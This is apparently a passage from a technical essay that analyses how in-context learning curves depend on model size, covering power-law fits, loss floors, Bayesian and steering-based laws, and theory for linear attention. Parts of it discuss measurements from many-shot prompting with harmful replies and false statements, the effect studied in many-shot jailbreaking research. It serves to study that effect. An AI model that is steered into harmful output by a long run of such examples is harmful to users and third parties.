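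Adding "not" to the prompt gives better evidence that larger models use a statement's meaning. When the prompt included a statement such as "the capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still favoured the named city in 97% of cases, about as often as without the "not". It evidently copied the city regardless of the statement's meaning. For the largest Pythia model, adding "not" reduced the share from 51% to 9%.

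### From one statement to many

The results for Claude and Cerebras-GPT don't necessarily conflict, because they describe different parts of a curve. A test with one false statement measures how far a model moves at the start, while the exponent describes what happens as examples accumulate. In a hypothetical case, a small model starts with odds of 1 to 10 of giving a false answer, and each example doubles them. A large model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, but each example multiplies them by eight. After one example, the small model is more likely to give the false answer (17% versus 0.8%), but after four, the large model is (80% versus 62%).

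In the closest test of this question, Fouilhé and colleagues gave the Pythia models one, two, four or eight copies of a false statement about a capital. With one copy, the smallest model favoured the false capital 96% of the time, the 2.8-billion-parameter model 29% of the time and the largest model 51% of the time. With two copies, every size favoured it between 85% and 97% of the time. The second copy therefore raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's rate by at least 56 points, while the smallest model's rate could have risen by at most four.

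The larger models' curves are much steeper here in points gained. But these models started lower and rose to roughly the same level as the small ones, so the test doesn't show them overtaking the small ones. A second copy of the sentence also adds no new evidence. It may mainly make the sentence look like a pattern to continue, and Kukreja and colleagues found that a tendency to copy increases with model size.

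Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same claim had a similar effect. The table shows how often the Qwen3 base models gave the false answer after this passage, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Parameters | One false sentence | Longer false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 89% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 77% | 96% |
| 4 billion | 61% | 95% |
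| 8 billion | 39% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 96% |

Larger models lose their advantage once the false claim has more support, though percentages this close to 100 could hide a remaining difference between models. The three instruction-tuned Ministral models were exceptions. They gave the false answer only 71% to 76% of the time after the longer passage, so post-training can preserve some resistance.

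These results also depend on the prompt's wording. The share of answers that one Qwen3 model gave from memory varied by 95 percentage points across different phrasings of the question. A difference between model sizes found with one wording may therefore not hold with another.

Older studies also suggest that the amount of false material matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In one, models given a single altered passage kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, models given 50 to 100 passages did so less than 3.6% of the time. But the paper also cites a study in which models followed fluent false text 96% of the time, so how convincing a passage is can matter as much as the number of passages.

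Li and colleagues compared statements and examples most directly, by removing each in turn from their prompts. Removing the statement of the false theory raised the Reality Rate of the Qwen3 base models by an average of 7.5 points, while removing the worked examples raised it by 29.8 points. So for the same false rules, the examples were about four times as influential as the statement. But the examples took up more text, and we can't tell from an average over model sizes whether their influence grows with size.

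Having learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany helps a model reject the claim that Munich is, but no fact contradicts an insulting tone. Resistance to harmful examples must come largely from what the model learned about how to respond, including its safety training. The better factual knowledge of larger models may therefore offer little protection against a long run of harmful examples.

To find out whether model size has a different effect with one false statement than with many false examples, researchers would have to vary the number of examples and the model size together. They could take base models from one family, choose facts that every size knows, and show each model from one to several hundred different false examples. Measuring the loss on both the true and the false answer would reveal differences that percentages hide near 100%. Control prompts that repeat the same example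 would show how much of the effect comes from copying, and neutral text of the same length would show how much comes from prompt length.

If the larger models resisted the first examples but then changed faster, their curves would cross those of the smaller models, as in the invented case. If they stayed more resistant throughout, size alone would poorly explain the larger exponents in the Claude family, and the harmful content or the models' later training would be more likely explanations.

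## Which part of the curve changes with model size?

If larger Claude 2.0 models have larger exponents, then size changes how fast a model learns from examples. But in an appendix to the same paper, Anil and colleagues also fitted curves to an older model family, using a formula in which size lowers the floor but doesn't change the exponent. The difference matters most for long prompts. A larger exponent makes the bigger model's reducible loss an ever smaller fraction of the smaller model's as examples are added, whereas a lower floor alone gives the bigger model the same lead in nats after 100 examples as after one.

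### Two descriptions in one paper

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 2.0 family, five sizes | Older family, four sizes, up to 52 billion parameters |
| Examples | Harmful replies | TruthfulQA and GSM8K |
| Method | A separate power law for each size | One formula for all sizes |
| Exponent | Larger in larger models | The same for every size |
| Floor | No values given | Lower in larger models |

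TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems. The two descriptions could both be right, because they are based on different models and tasks. The claim that a shared exponent gives a more precise description is qualified with "at least on some datasets", and the claim about larger exponents is also hedged.

Their general formula for harmful replies includes a floor, but when they discuss model size, they don't say whether each Claude fit had its own floor or set it to zero. That choice alone can make the exponents differ.

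### The bounded power law

The appendix starts from a formula for a single model:

loss = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant, n_c, is roughly the number of shots at which the curve begins to fall. At zero shots the bracket equals 1, so the loss is C + K instead of infinity. Well beyond n_c, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters and the formula is close to an ordinary power law. With invented values of C = 2, n_c = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0.3, the loss is 2.3 nats at zero shots, 1.3 at 12 and 0.8 at 60.

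On log-log axes, the curve starts flat, falls, then flattens again. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) sketched the same shape for training curves, with a small-data region, a power-law region and a region of irreducible error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that a single exponent describes only the middle region.

The flat start can therefore distort a comparison of sizes even after the floor K is subtracted. Under the bounded law, the slope of log(loss − K) against log n is −α·n/(n + n_c). At 12 shots, the slope has reached three-quarters of its final value, −α, for a model with n_c = 4, but only a quarter for a model with n_c = 36. If both models have the same α, the second would seem to learn three times more slowly, although it only started later.

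The data may not require n_c at all. Anil and colleagues concede that the bounded law may fit well because it has an extra parameter. Arora and colleagues tested this on seven instruction-tuned models. The average error, relative to the mean probability, was 0.1637 for the bounded law and 0.1675 for the plain power law, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. They also found that a logistic curve in the logarithm of n is almost the same formula and fits about as well. A fitted value of n_c is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

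### The double scaling law

To describe all the sizes at once, Anil and colleagues replaced the floor with a term that depends on the number of parameters, N:

nll(n, N) = C_n(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood. The first term is the bounded power law without its floor, and it does not depend on model size. C_n is the loss that examples can remove, n_c is the number of shots at which the loss begins to fall, and α_n is the exponent for shots.

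The second term is the floor, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and it depends only on model size. C_N is the floor that the formula gives for a vanishingly small model, N_c is the size at which the floor starts to fall, and α_N is how fast it then falls. The formula's loss goes to zero as n and N both increase without limit. That can't be exactly right for free-text answers, because even a perfect predictor couldn't know which of several good wordings comes next.

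The whole family shares six constants, whereas four separate bounded laws would need 16, so a good fit is more informative here than an equally good fit with 16 constants. Anil and colleagues judge the fit accurate on both datasets but provide only plots, with no error figures. The GSM8K plot also covers only about 2 to 16 shots, a narrow range for estimating an exponent.

The law implies that the gap between two model sizes' curves is the same number of nats at every shot count, because subtracting one curve from the other cancels the first term. Anyone can check this without fitting anything.

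Ordinary text partly follows this pattern. To check whether their equal gains depended on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens, Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss from various positions to the last token of an 8,192-token window. This fall still varied only slightly with model size, and from some starting positions it was slightly larger in small models. But most of the gap in loss between model sizes formed within the first ten tokens, which a law with a constant gap can't describe. The law may suit worked examples better, because even a zero-shot prompt usually contains a question longer than ten tokens.

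### Same exponent, different slopes

A lower loss floor can look much like faster learning. For example, two hypothetical models could both have loss = n^(−0.5) + K, where the floor K is 1.0 for the small model and 0.1 for the large one.

| Shots | Small model: loss | Probability | Large model: loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 14% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 25 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.3 | 74% |
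| 100 | 1.1 | 33% | 0.2 | 82% |

The small model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.1 nats, and the large model's falls from 1.1 to 0.2. Both gain 0.9 nats and have a true exponent of 0.5. But on log-log axes, a straight line through the first and last points gives the small model an apparent exponent of log(2.0/1.1)/log(100), or 0.13, and the large model log(1.1/0.2)/log(100), or 0.37. The large model's probability also rises more, by 49 points compared with 20 for the small model.

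The size of this distortion follows from the slope of the curve at a single point. Write L for the loss:

L = C·n^(−α) + K

dL/dn = −α·C·n^(−α−1)

The slope on log-log axes is d(log L)/d(log n), which equals (n/L)·(dL/dn). Substituting gives

slope = −α·C·n^(−α)/L = −α·(L − K)/L

The apparent exponent at any point is therefore the true exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. With one example, half of the small model's loss is above its floor, so its apparent exponent is 0.25. With 100 examples, the share is one-eleventh and the apparent exponent is 0.05. The large model's apparent exponent falls from 0.45 to 0.25 over the same range, ending where the small model's began. Neither model's apparent exponent ever reaches the true value of 0.5. For the bounded law, the same derivation gives one more factor, n/(n + n_c).

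Mistaking these slopes for true exponents leads to large errors further along the curve. Extending the two straight lines to 10,000 examples gives losses of 0.60 for the small model and 0.04 for the large one, but the actual values are 1.01 and 0.11. For the small model, this means a predicted probability of 55% instead of the actual 36%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends subtracting the floor before reading a slope, but even then treats the slope as a local description that can differ between regimes. The subtraction matters in Meta's fits to Llama 2, which have exponents of 0.45 for the smallest model and 0.51 for the largest. Without it, the log-log slopes calculated from those fits are 0.145 and 0.157 after 50 tokens of context, but 0.065 and 0.061 after 500. A reader would conclude from the later slopes that the smaller model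 learns slightly faster.

After 500 tokens, the larger model's loss is 0.29 nats lower than the smaller model's. Its lower floor accounts for 0.21 nats of that gap, or nearly three-quarters, and the other 0.08 comes from having less reducible loss left. Both parts of the curve therefore seem to change with size in this family.

### Trading examples for parameters

Anil and colleagues used their fits to draw equivalence plots, which show how many extra examples a small model needs to match a larger one. The horizontal axis is the number of examples, the vertical axis is model size, and each line joins the combinations that give the same loss. The lines mark losses from 14 to 18 nats on TruthfulQA and from 70 to 170 nats on GSM8K. These losses are high because each is the total over all the tokens in an answer.

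The double law gives the shape of the lines. If F is the floor for a given size, that model reaches a loss of L at

n = n_c·[(C_n/(L − F))^(1/α_n) − 1]

As F approaches L, the required number of shots goes to infinity. More examples can therefore make up for fewer parameters only at losses above the smaller model's floor. In the invented example above, the large model needs one shot to reach 1.1 nats and the small model needs 100. To reach 1.05 nats, the large model still needs only about one, but the small model needs 400, and no number of shots gets it to 1.0.

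Anil and colleagues say that trading model size against examples requires "proportional changes" in the number of examples, but under their own formula, the number of examples that offsets a given change in size isn't fixed. The published plots also have no numbers on the size axis, so outsiders can't use them to work out how many examples would match the effect of doubling the parameters.

A changing exponent would bend the lines differently. If two models had the same floor and intercept but exponents of 0.3 and 0.5, the model with the smaller exponent could still reach any loss above the floor, but it would need about 46 examples to match the other's loss at 10, and about 2,150 to match its loss at 100. An equivalence plot can't show which case applies, because its lines come from a formula that already assumes the answer.

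### The questionnaire that broke the law

Anil and colleagues report that the double law doesn't seem to hold for a model-written questionnaire about psychopathic traits, although separate bounded power laws describe the same models well on that questionnaire. They don't explain why the double law seems to fail.

One likely reason is that floors can't differ much when the answers are yes or no. The equivalence plot for the questionnaire has lines down to 0.1 nats, at which a model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 90%. The double law requires the gap in loss between any two model sizes to be the same at every number of shots. Loss can't be negative, so that gap can't be larger than the smaller model's loss at the end of its curve. If the models start further apart than that, something in the shot term has to change with size.

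A larger model might begin with less reducible loss (a lower C_n) or start to improve after fewer examples (a lower n_c), even if its exponent is the same as a smaller model's. The double law holds three constants fixed across sizes and assumes a particular formula for the floor. Its failure means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

The appendix is still limited as evidence against the main text, because the shared exponent worked on misconceptions and maths problems but failed on the task that most resembles the harmful behaviour in the Claude comparison. A straight line on log-log axes is also better evidence of a true exponent when losses get close to zero, because a large floor would bend the line.

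### Reasons to expect a shared exponent

If the exponent comes from the task or the text, models of every size should have the same one. Mehta and Gupta (2025), in *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning*, derive power laws for in-context learning whose exponents depend on the task's structure, and report that exponents measured on synthetic tasks closely match the predicted ones. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent of a training curve from statistical properties of the text, and reports very good agreement across several architectures and datasets. A much earlier paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, concluded that training exponents probably depend on the problem domain or the data.

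None of the three works directly tests worked examples in a commercial model family. Two of them concern learning during training, and synthetic tasks leave out most of what distinguishes a large language model from a small one. A small model may also fail to use information in the examples, in which case its own limits would affect the curve as much as the task does. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the floor and the slope. These theories make a shared exponent a reasonable default, but a good measurement should override them.

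### Telling a changing exponent from a changing floor

Over a short range of examples, a change in the floor can offset a change in the exponent. The curves n^(−0.5) + 1.0 and 1.1·n^(−0.4) + 0.9 differ by at most about 0.03 nats between 1 and 32 shots. At 1,024 shots the gap is 0.06 nats and has the opposite sign. An experiment that stops at 32 shots therefore needs very precise measurements to distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.4. Prompts long enough to show the curve flattening constrain the exponent more than extra measurements in the middle.

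Fitting a floor removes one source of error but can introduce another, because a fit that puts the floor too high will also make the exponent too large. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits floors and exponents to error as training compute grows. With 10,000 answers sampled for each problem, the harder benchmark, MATH, has a floor of about 0.45 and an exponent of 0.58, while GSM8K has a floor near zero and an exponent of 0.38. The paper attributes the larger exponent to the greater room for improvement on MATH, but a floor set too high would produce the same combination, so the fit needs checking.

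Its back-tests help to judge this by checking whether the constants stay stable as the range of data changes. For MATH, the exponent for compute was stable across three orders of magnitude of compute, which makes an accident of fitting less likely. One exponent in a more complicated formula was stable across only one order of magnitude. Researchers could test in-context curves the same way, by dropping the longest prompts, then the next longest, and checking whether the exponent for each model size stays stable.

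Error bars would show whether differences between model sizes exceed the noise, but they would have to account for how the prompts were made. Anil and colleagues made each set of prompts by shortening one long list of examples from the front, so prompts of every length ended with the same test question. This makes the curve smoother, but it also correlates the errors along it. To get a valid range for the exponent, researchers would have to resample whole lists and refit the curve each time. Using the same lists for every model size would make the difference between two exponents more precise than either exponent alone.

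The fitting method adds uncertainty too. Arora and colleagues first used Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, but the results were noisy and the fits for some formulas were clearly poor. They then switched to L-BFGS. If an exponent changes with the optimiser, it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

The most direct test would fit the same data in three ways. With five sizes and a plain power law, giving each size its own C, α and K takes 15 constants. Sharing either the exponent α or the floor K across sizes takes 11. The version with 15 will fit the measured points at least as well as the others, so the comparison should use points left out of the fits, preferably from the longest prompts. If the shared exponent predicts those points just as well, there is no good reason to say that the exponent changes. If a shared floor also predicts them equally well, the data can't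 distinguish between the two explanations. This is a fairer test of a shared exponent than the double law, because each size can still have its own intercept. It doesn't test whether such a formula also predicts sizes outside the fit.

### Small models that haven't finished training

Even a well-measured difference in exponents might come from how the models were trained rather than from their size. Developers can train every size for the same number of steps, which means the same amount of text if the batch size is equal, or with the same amount of compute, which gives small models more steps. This choice can change how large the effect of size appears.

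Arora and colleagues trained their toy models both ways. The table gives the loss on text that the models had not trained on.

| Layers | Parameters | Equal steps | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 million | 1.826 | 1.480 |
| 3 | 22.1 million | 1.382 | 1.341 |
| 4 | 29.2 million | 1.355 | 1.333 |
| 8 | 57.5 million | 1.336 | 1.330 |
| 16 | 114.2 million | 1.332 | 1.330 |

When all models were trained for the same number of steps, the small ones hadn't finished learning. Only models with at least three layers showed in-context learning on this task, and among those the gap between the smallest and the largest was 0.050 nats with equal steps but 0.011 with equal compute. So nearly four-fifths of the apparent advantage of size came from undertraining. All the formulas for the in-context curve also fitted the equal-steps models somewhat worse than the equal-compute models.

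The undertraining also distorted conclusions about fine-tuning. When the models were trained for equal steps, fine-tuning seemed to change what small models had learned about each task much faster than what large models had learned. Training with equal compute removed most of that difference. Arora and colleagues say their fine-tuning experiments had overstated the effect of scale, but they did not measure an inflated in-context exponent. The result is a reason to check the training of the Claude models, but it is not by itself evidence that their exponents are wrong.

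A similar problem affected exponents directly in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), which studied programs that learn by acting in games and in a task built from images of digits. In the digit task, making the program consider rewards further in the future seemed to lower the exponent for the amount of experience. But undertraining had affected the measurement, so the paper doesn't treat the drop as clear evidence of an effect.

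Comparing large language models trained on an equal number of tokens may understate the effect of size, whereas comparing the toy models after an equal number of steps overstated it. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on the same amount of text, so the smallest had 2,400 training tokens per parameter and the largest fewer than two. The smallest had probably learned most of what it could, while the largest could still have improved a good deal.

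Some evidence suggests that longer training doesn't always matter. Olsson and colleagues found that a model's gain between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same just after an early change in training as it was much later. But, as the Llama 2 fits showed, that measure can stay level while the exponent changes.

Fitting the curve to checkpoints from each model's training would show whether this happens. If the small model's exponent is still rising when its training ends, part of its difference from the large model comes from a difference in training. Researchers could also compare the finished small model with an earlier checkpoint of the large one that has the same loss on ordinary text. If their exponents are equal, that would suggest that the speed of in-context learning depends on how well a model predicts text in general, and that extra parameters help mainly by improving those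 predictions.

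## Why would model size change the speed of learning?

Existing measurements don't show whether model size changes the exponent, the floor or both. A theory that derived the change from how the models work could help to decide, but it would have to predict a number, such as how much the exponent rises, or how many fewer examples a model needs, when the parameter count doubles. Most explanations account for the general shape of a learning curve but don't predict the effect of size, which still has to be measured.

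### Averaging over the examples

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues show how a power law could arise from the way attention heads combine information. Their toy model handles prompts such as "banana→yellow, grass→green, blood→red, sky→" in three stages. The early layers gather what each example shows into a vector at its last token. A single attention head then averages these vectors with equal weight and passes the result to the position where the answer will appear. The remaining layers produce an answer using only the question and this average. The design simplifies earlier findings that one "task vector" can carry what a model learns from about ten examples.

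Suppose each vector is a single number. Call the number from example i v_i, the average over n examples h_n, and the average over all possible examples v. Let f(h) be the probability of the demonstrated answer when the head passes on the value h. A Taylor expansion approximates f near v:

f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(h_n − v) + ½·f″(v)·(h_n − v)²

Averaged over many random prompts, the middle term vanishes, because h_n is as far above v as below it on average. The last term doesn't vanish, because a squared deviation is never negative. If single examples have a variance of σ², the mean of n examples has a variance of σ²/n, so

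average f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + ½·f″(v)·σ²/n

The omitted terms shrink faster than 1/n. (With real vectors, matrices replace f″ and σ². The published version also leaves out the ½, which doesn't affect the exponent.) The gap between the average probability and its limit therefore halves whenever the number of examples doubles. If noise in the average lowers the probability by 8 percentage points with 10 examples, it lowers it by 4 with 20 and 2 with 40. The loss approaches its limit in the same way, as long as the limiting probability is above zero.

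This gives a power law with an exponent of 1 at every model size. A larger model might have less scattered vectors (a smaller σ²) or a higher limit f(v), and either could reduce the number of examples it needs. But these differences change only the intercept and the floor, so the toy model explains why a power law might appear but not why larger models would have larger exponents. An exponent of 1 is also about twice those that Meta's researchers fitted for Llama 2, although theirs describe positions in ordinary text, not worked examples.

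Anil and colleagues add a second mechanism that leads to the same exponent. The weights in an attention head add up to one, and some of the weight goes to a marker at the start of the text. If the marker gets r times as much weight as one example, its share after n examples is r/(n + r). With r = 4, the marker has all the weight when there are no examples, half after four and a fifth after 16. This share equals 1/(1 + n/r), which is a bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and with r in place of n_c.

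Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model can't be how language models work, because real curves level off at both ends and the toy model's power law levels off only when there are many examples. This is a fair criticism of the first mechanism as a description of the whole curve, though a Taylor expansion that drops small terms was never meant to describe the first few shots. The criticism doesn't apply to the second mechanism, because the marker's share is finite at zero shots. The objection also rests on fits that barely distinguish the formulas. The larger problem is that Anil and colleagues leave testing both mechanisms to future work.

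A difference in r between model sizes, like any difference in n_c, could look like a difference in exponent. But the toy model doesn't imply that r falls as models grow, so we can only use r to describe such a difference after we find one.

### Examples as evidence

In the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, each example is evidence about which task the model faces. The simplest case has two possible behaviours, the one in the examples and the model's usual one. Their priors are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, and an example has probability P⁺ under the first and P⁻ under the second.

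By Bayes' theorem, one example multiplies the odds of the demonstrated behaviour by P⁺/P⁻. The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and all equally informative, so n examples multiply the odds by this ratio n times. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds) = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n·E·ln(P⁺/P⁻)

E is the efficiency, a fitted constant that allows an example to count for more or less than one full update. It is needed because real examples contain varying numbers of tokens and vary in how informative they are. (Arora and colleagues write it as K, which here stands for the floor.)

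If w is the probability that corresponds to these odds, the model gives the next demonstrated answer a probability of

p = w·P⁺ + (1 − w)·P⁻

Substituting for w gives the published form of the law:

p = [ρ⁺·(P⁺)^(En+1) + ρ⁻·(P⁻)^(En+1)] / [ρ⁺·(P⁺)^(En) + ρ⁻·(P⁻)^(En)]

Suppose the demonstrated behaviour starts with odds of one in a million. Reaching even odds takes ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats of evidence. That is about 28 shots if each supplies 0.5 nats, or about 14 if each supplies 1.0 nat.

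| Shots at 0.5 nats each | Shots at 1.0 nat each | Probability of the demonstrated behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2% |
| 24 | 12 | 14% |
| 28 | 14 | 55% |
| 32 | 16 | 90% |

A larger model could learn from fewer examples because it gets more evidence from each one or because it starts with a higher prior. In principle, the shape of the curve can distinguish these explanations. Doubling the evidence per shot halves the number of shots needed to reach any point on the curve. Multiplying the prior odds by ten adds 2.3 nats before the first shot, which saves about five shots at 0.5 nats each, wherever on the curve the threshold lies.

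The Bayesian law with two behaviours has no exponent to compare with those of the Claude models. Near the end of its curve, each shot removes a fixed share of the reducible loss (about 39% at 0.5 nats per shot), whereas a power law removes a fixed share with each doubling of the number of shots. The exponent of a power law fitted to this curve would therefore depend on the range of shots.

### Efficiency in small and large toy models

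Arora and colleagues used their toy models to see how the constants vary with size. They had trained these models on strings of symbols from five random processes in equal proportions. Each test prompt listed strings of 3 to 10 symbols from one of the processes, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the last symbol of each string.

The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be when the five processes are equally common in training. This is a useful check because a formula with this many adjustable constants could fit the curves well even if the priors made no sense.

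The fitted efficiency tended to rise with string length, particularly in the larger models. This is plausible because a string of ten symbols gives more evidence about which process produced it than a string of three does, and a larger model may be better at using the extra symbols. The same pattern appeared whether the models had trained with equal compute or for an equal number of steps, so undertraining of the small models probably isn't the whole explanation.

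But researchers get the efficiency by fitting the formula to a curve they have already measured. The theory includes no rule for how efficiency depends on the number of layers or parameters, so it can't be used to predict what the next size up will do.

Efficiencies are also hard to compare on their own, because the evidence per shot is the efficiency multiplied by ln(P⁺/P⁻). In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, the fitted efficiency was 0.40 for judging statements true or false and 0.015 for answering harmful requests, but a true-or-false example did not necessarily supply 27 times as much evidence. If the usual behaviour makes a harmful reply extremely unlikely, each such reply could be strong evidence despite the low efficiency. Any comparison between model sizes needs this product, and Arora and colleagues list fitted constants for only one size of Llama.

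### Evidence that grows more slowly than the examples

The Bayesian law treats the hundredth example as being as informative as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, drop this assumption. In their formula, the evidence grows as a power of the number of examples:

ln(odds) = b + γ·n^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds and γ sets the scale of the evidence. The resulting probability is an S-shaped curve when plotted against n^(1−α). If α is zero, evidence accumulates steadily as before. If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

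The odds become even after (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) shots. With a prior of one in a million and α = 0.5, that is about 760 shots if γ is 0.5 and about 190 if γ is 1.0. Doubling γ, the scale of the evidence, now divides the number of shots by four instead of two, so a larger model with a modestly higher γ could need far fewer examples.

Bigelow and colleagues, though, took the exponent from a power law that others had observed in the loss, C·n^(−α), not from anything inside the models. They summed this power law over the examples, which gives a total that grows as n^(1−α), and used that total in place of steadily accumulating evidence. Their formula therefore assumes the power law and can't explain it.

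A larger value of the borrowed exponent, α, means faster learning in the power law for loss but slower accumulation of evidence in this formula. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and C stayed the same, the evidence from 100 examples would fall by 28%. Inserting the Claude models' larger exponents would therefore tend to make the larger models learn more slowly, the opposite of what Anil and colleagues measured. In this framework, a higher γ or a higher prior more easily explains an advantage for larger models.

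### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues' most distinctive evidence comes from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. They averaged the activations for answers that matched a certain personality and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They then added a multiple m of this difference to the activations at one layer while the model processed a prompt.

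If the model encodes the personality as a direction in its activations, steering should add the same amount to the log odds for any prompt, just as a change of prior would. The full formula is

ln(odds) = a·m + b + γ·n^(1−α)

where a is how strongly steering affects the odds. Four constants then have to describe every combination of steering strength and number of examples.

The main tests used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions on traits and views such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 examples, and the researchers drew 100 random prompts for each condition. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others.

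| Model | Correlation for answer probabilities | Correlation for shots to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also worked on a task with reversed sentiment labels (correlation of 0.96), but it worked less well on traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science (0.87).

These results support treating the prior and the evidence as separate quantities. Steering towards a personality mostly shifted the curve towards fewer examples, and steering away from it mostly shifted the curve towards more. If steering had changed how much the models learned from each example, the curves for different steering strengths would have had different shapes, and a single pair of values for γ and α would have fitted them poorly.

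The correlations overstate how good the fits are, because predictions can rise and fall with the results while being consistently too high or too low. Most of the held-out steering strengths also lay between strengths used for fitting. The formula failed when the steering was too strong, because the models' answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

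Bigelow and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which learned substantially faster than the smaller ones and adopted the personalities after only a few examples. The formula described its behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.98, but only after the researchers had fitted the constants to the larger model's own answers. The theory did not predict the faster learning, but comparing the constants could still help to identify its source. If the 70-billion-parameter model differs from the 8-billion one mainly in b, it started closer to the personality, and if it differs mainly in γ, each example had a larger effect on it.

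### How more evidence could look like a larger exponent

The same formula suggests one way larger models could show larger exponents in a power-law fit. Two hypothetical models both have b = −8 and α = 0.5, but γ is 1.0 for the small model and 1.5 for the large one. The table gives their losses on a yes-or-no question.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 1 shot (nats) | 7.0 | 6.5 |
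| Loss at 64 shots (nats) | 0.69 | 0.018 |
| Shots to even odds | 64 | 28 |
| Slope of a straight line on log-log axes | −0.56 | −1.41 |

Fitting a power law without a floor through these two points would give the large model an exponent two and a half times the small model's, even though the models differ only in how much evidence they get from the examples. The loss falls steeply towards zero once the odds pass even, and the large model reaches that stage sooner.

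This could be part of what happened in the Claude comparison. But harmful replies in free text can be worded in many ways, so the loss on them doesn't fall to zero this way, and the example shouldn't be taken as an explanation of those curves. It does show that the fitted exponent can be larger even when nothing inside the model scales differently with the number of examples.

### Layers as steps of learning

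To predict the effect of size, a theory has to include the parts of a model that grow. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives learning curves from a model's depth (its number of layers) and width (the number of values it stores at each position).

The drawback is that the task is much simpler. Each prompt contains examples in which a hidden linear rule turns a list of D numbers into a single output, and the model has to predict the output for a new list. The attention is also linear, which makes the mathematics tractable. In the main setting, the trained model in effect carries out gradient descent inside the prompt. It starts from a guess of zero, and each layer adjusts the guess to reduce the errors on the examples, so a model with more layers takes more steps.

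In the simplest version, the input numbers are independent and vary by the same amount, and the outputs contain no noise. Call the number of examples divided by D the ratio q. As a share of the error with no examples, the remaining error is then 1/(1 + q) for one layer and 1 − q for unlimited layers, until it reaches zero at q = 1. (The paper prints the one-layer result as (1 + q)^(−2), but its own general formula gives 1/(1 + q).)

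| Examples per input dimension (q) | Error with one layer | Error with unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% |

Here depth clearly makes the curve steeper, by an amount that follows from the theory. The one-layer model's error follows a bounded power law with an exponent of 1, while the deep model's error falls linearly, reaching zero once there are as many examples as unknowns. The advantage of depth is greatest at that point and then fades, because a single step of gradient descent is enough when the prompt is very long.

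The result depends on the training data. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, but in the same way in every prompt, the model can store that pattern in its weights. One layer is again enough for very long prompts, but the stored solution fails when the pattern changes. If the pattern differs from prompt to prompt, the model must use a general procedure, and more layers help however long the prompt is. This case is probably the closest to language, where prompts vary widely in subject and format.

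For this case, Bordelon and colleagues derive a scaling law for data whose variation itself follows power laws:

loss ≈ c_t·t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_N·N^(−νβ) + c_L·L^(−β) + c_P·P^(−νβ)

Here t is training time, N is width, L is depth and P is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants β and ν describe how difficult the tasks are. With β = 1 and ν = 1.5, doubling the depth halves the third term, and doubling the number of examples cuts the last term by about 65%.

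The exponent for examples, νβ, does not depend on width or depth. A larger model has a lower floor but the same exponent, as in the double scaling law that Anil and colleagues fitted to misconceptions and maths problems. The regression theory therefore gives that law some independent support. It also suggests that a single term for the number of parameters is too simple. In the simulations, models that grew only in width or only in depth eventually stopped improving because the other dimension limited them, so two models with equal parameter counts could have different floors.

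Mehta and Gupta give the same kind of additive law, also with a context exponent that doesn't depend on model size. But four of the five "theoretical" exponents in their main comparison don't follow from their formula, so their result adds little support.

Bordelon and colleagues derived each exponent in their law by letting three of the four quantities grow without limit and varying the fourth, so the law is exact only in those limits. Depth and prompt length could still interact at ordinary sizes. In the simplest version of the task, depth changes the whole shape of the curve when the number of examples is close to the number of unknowns, but makes no difference in the limit. Something similar could happen in language models, where an experiment with a few dozen shots might find steeper curves for larger models even if all sizes shared an exponent in the long run.

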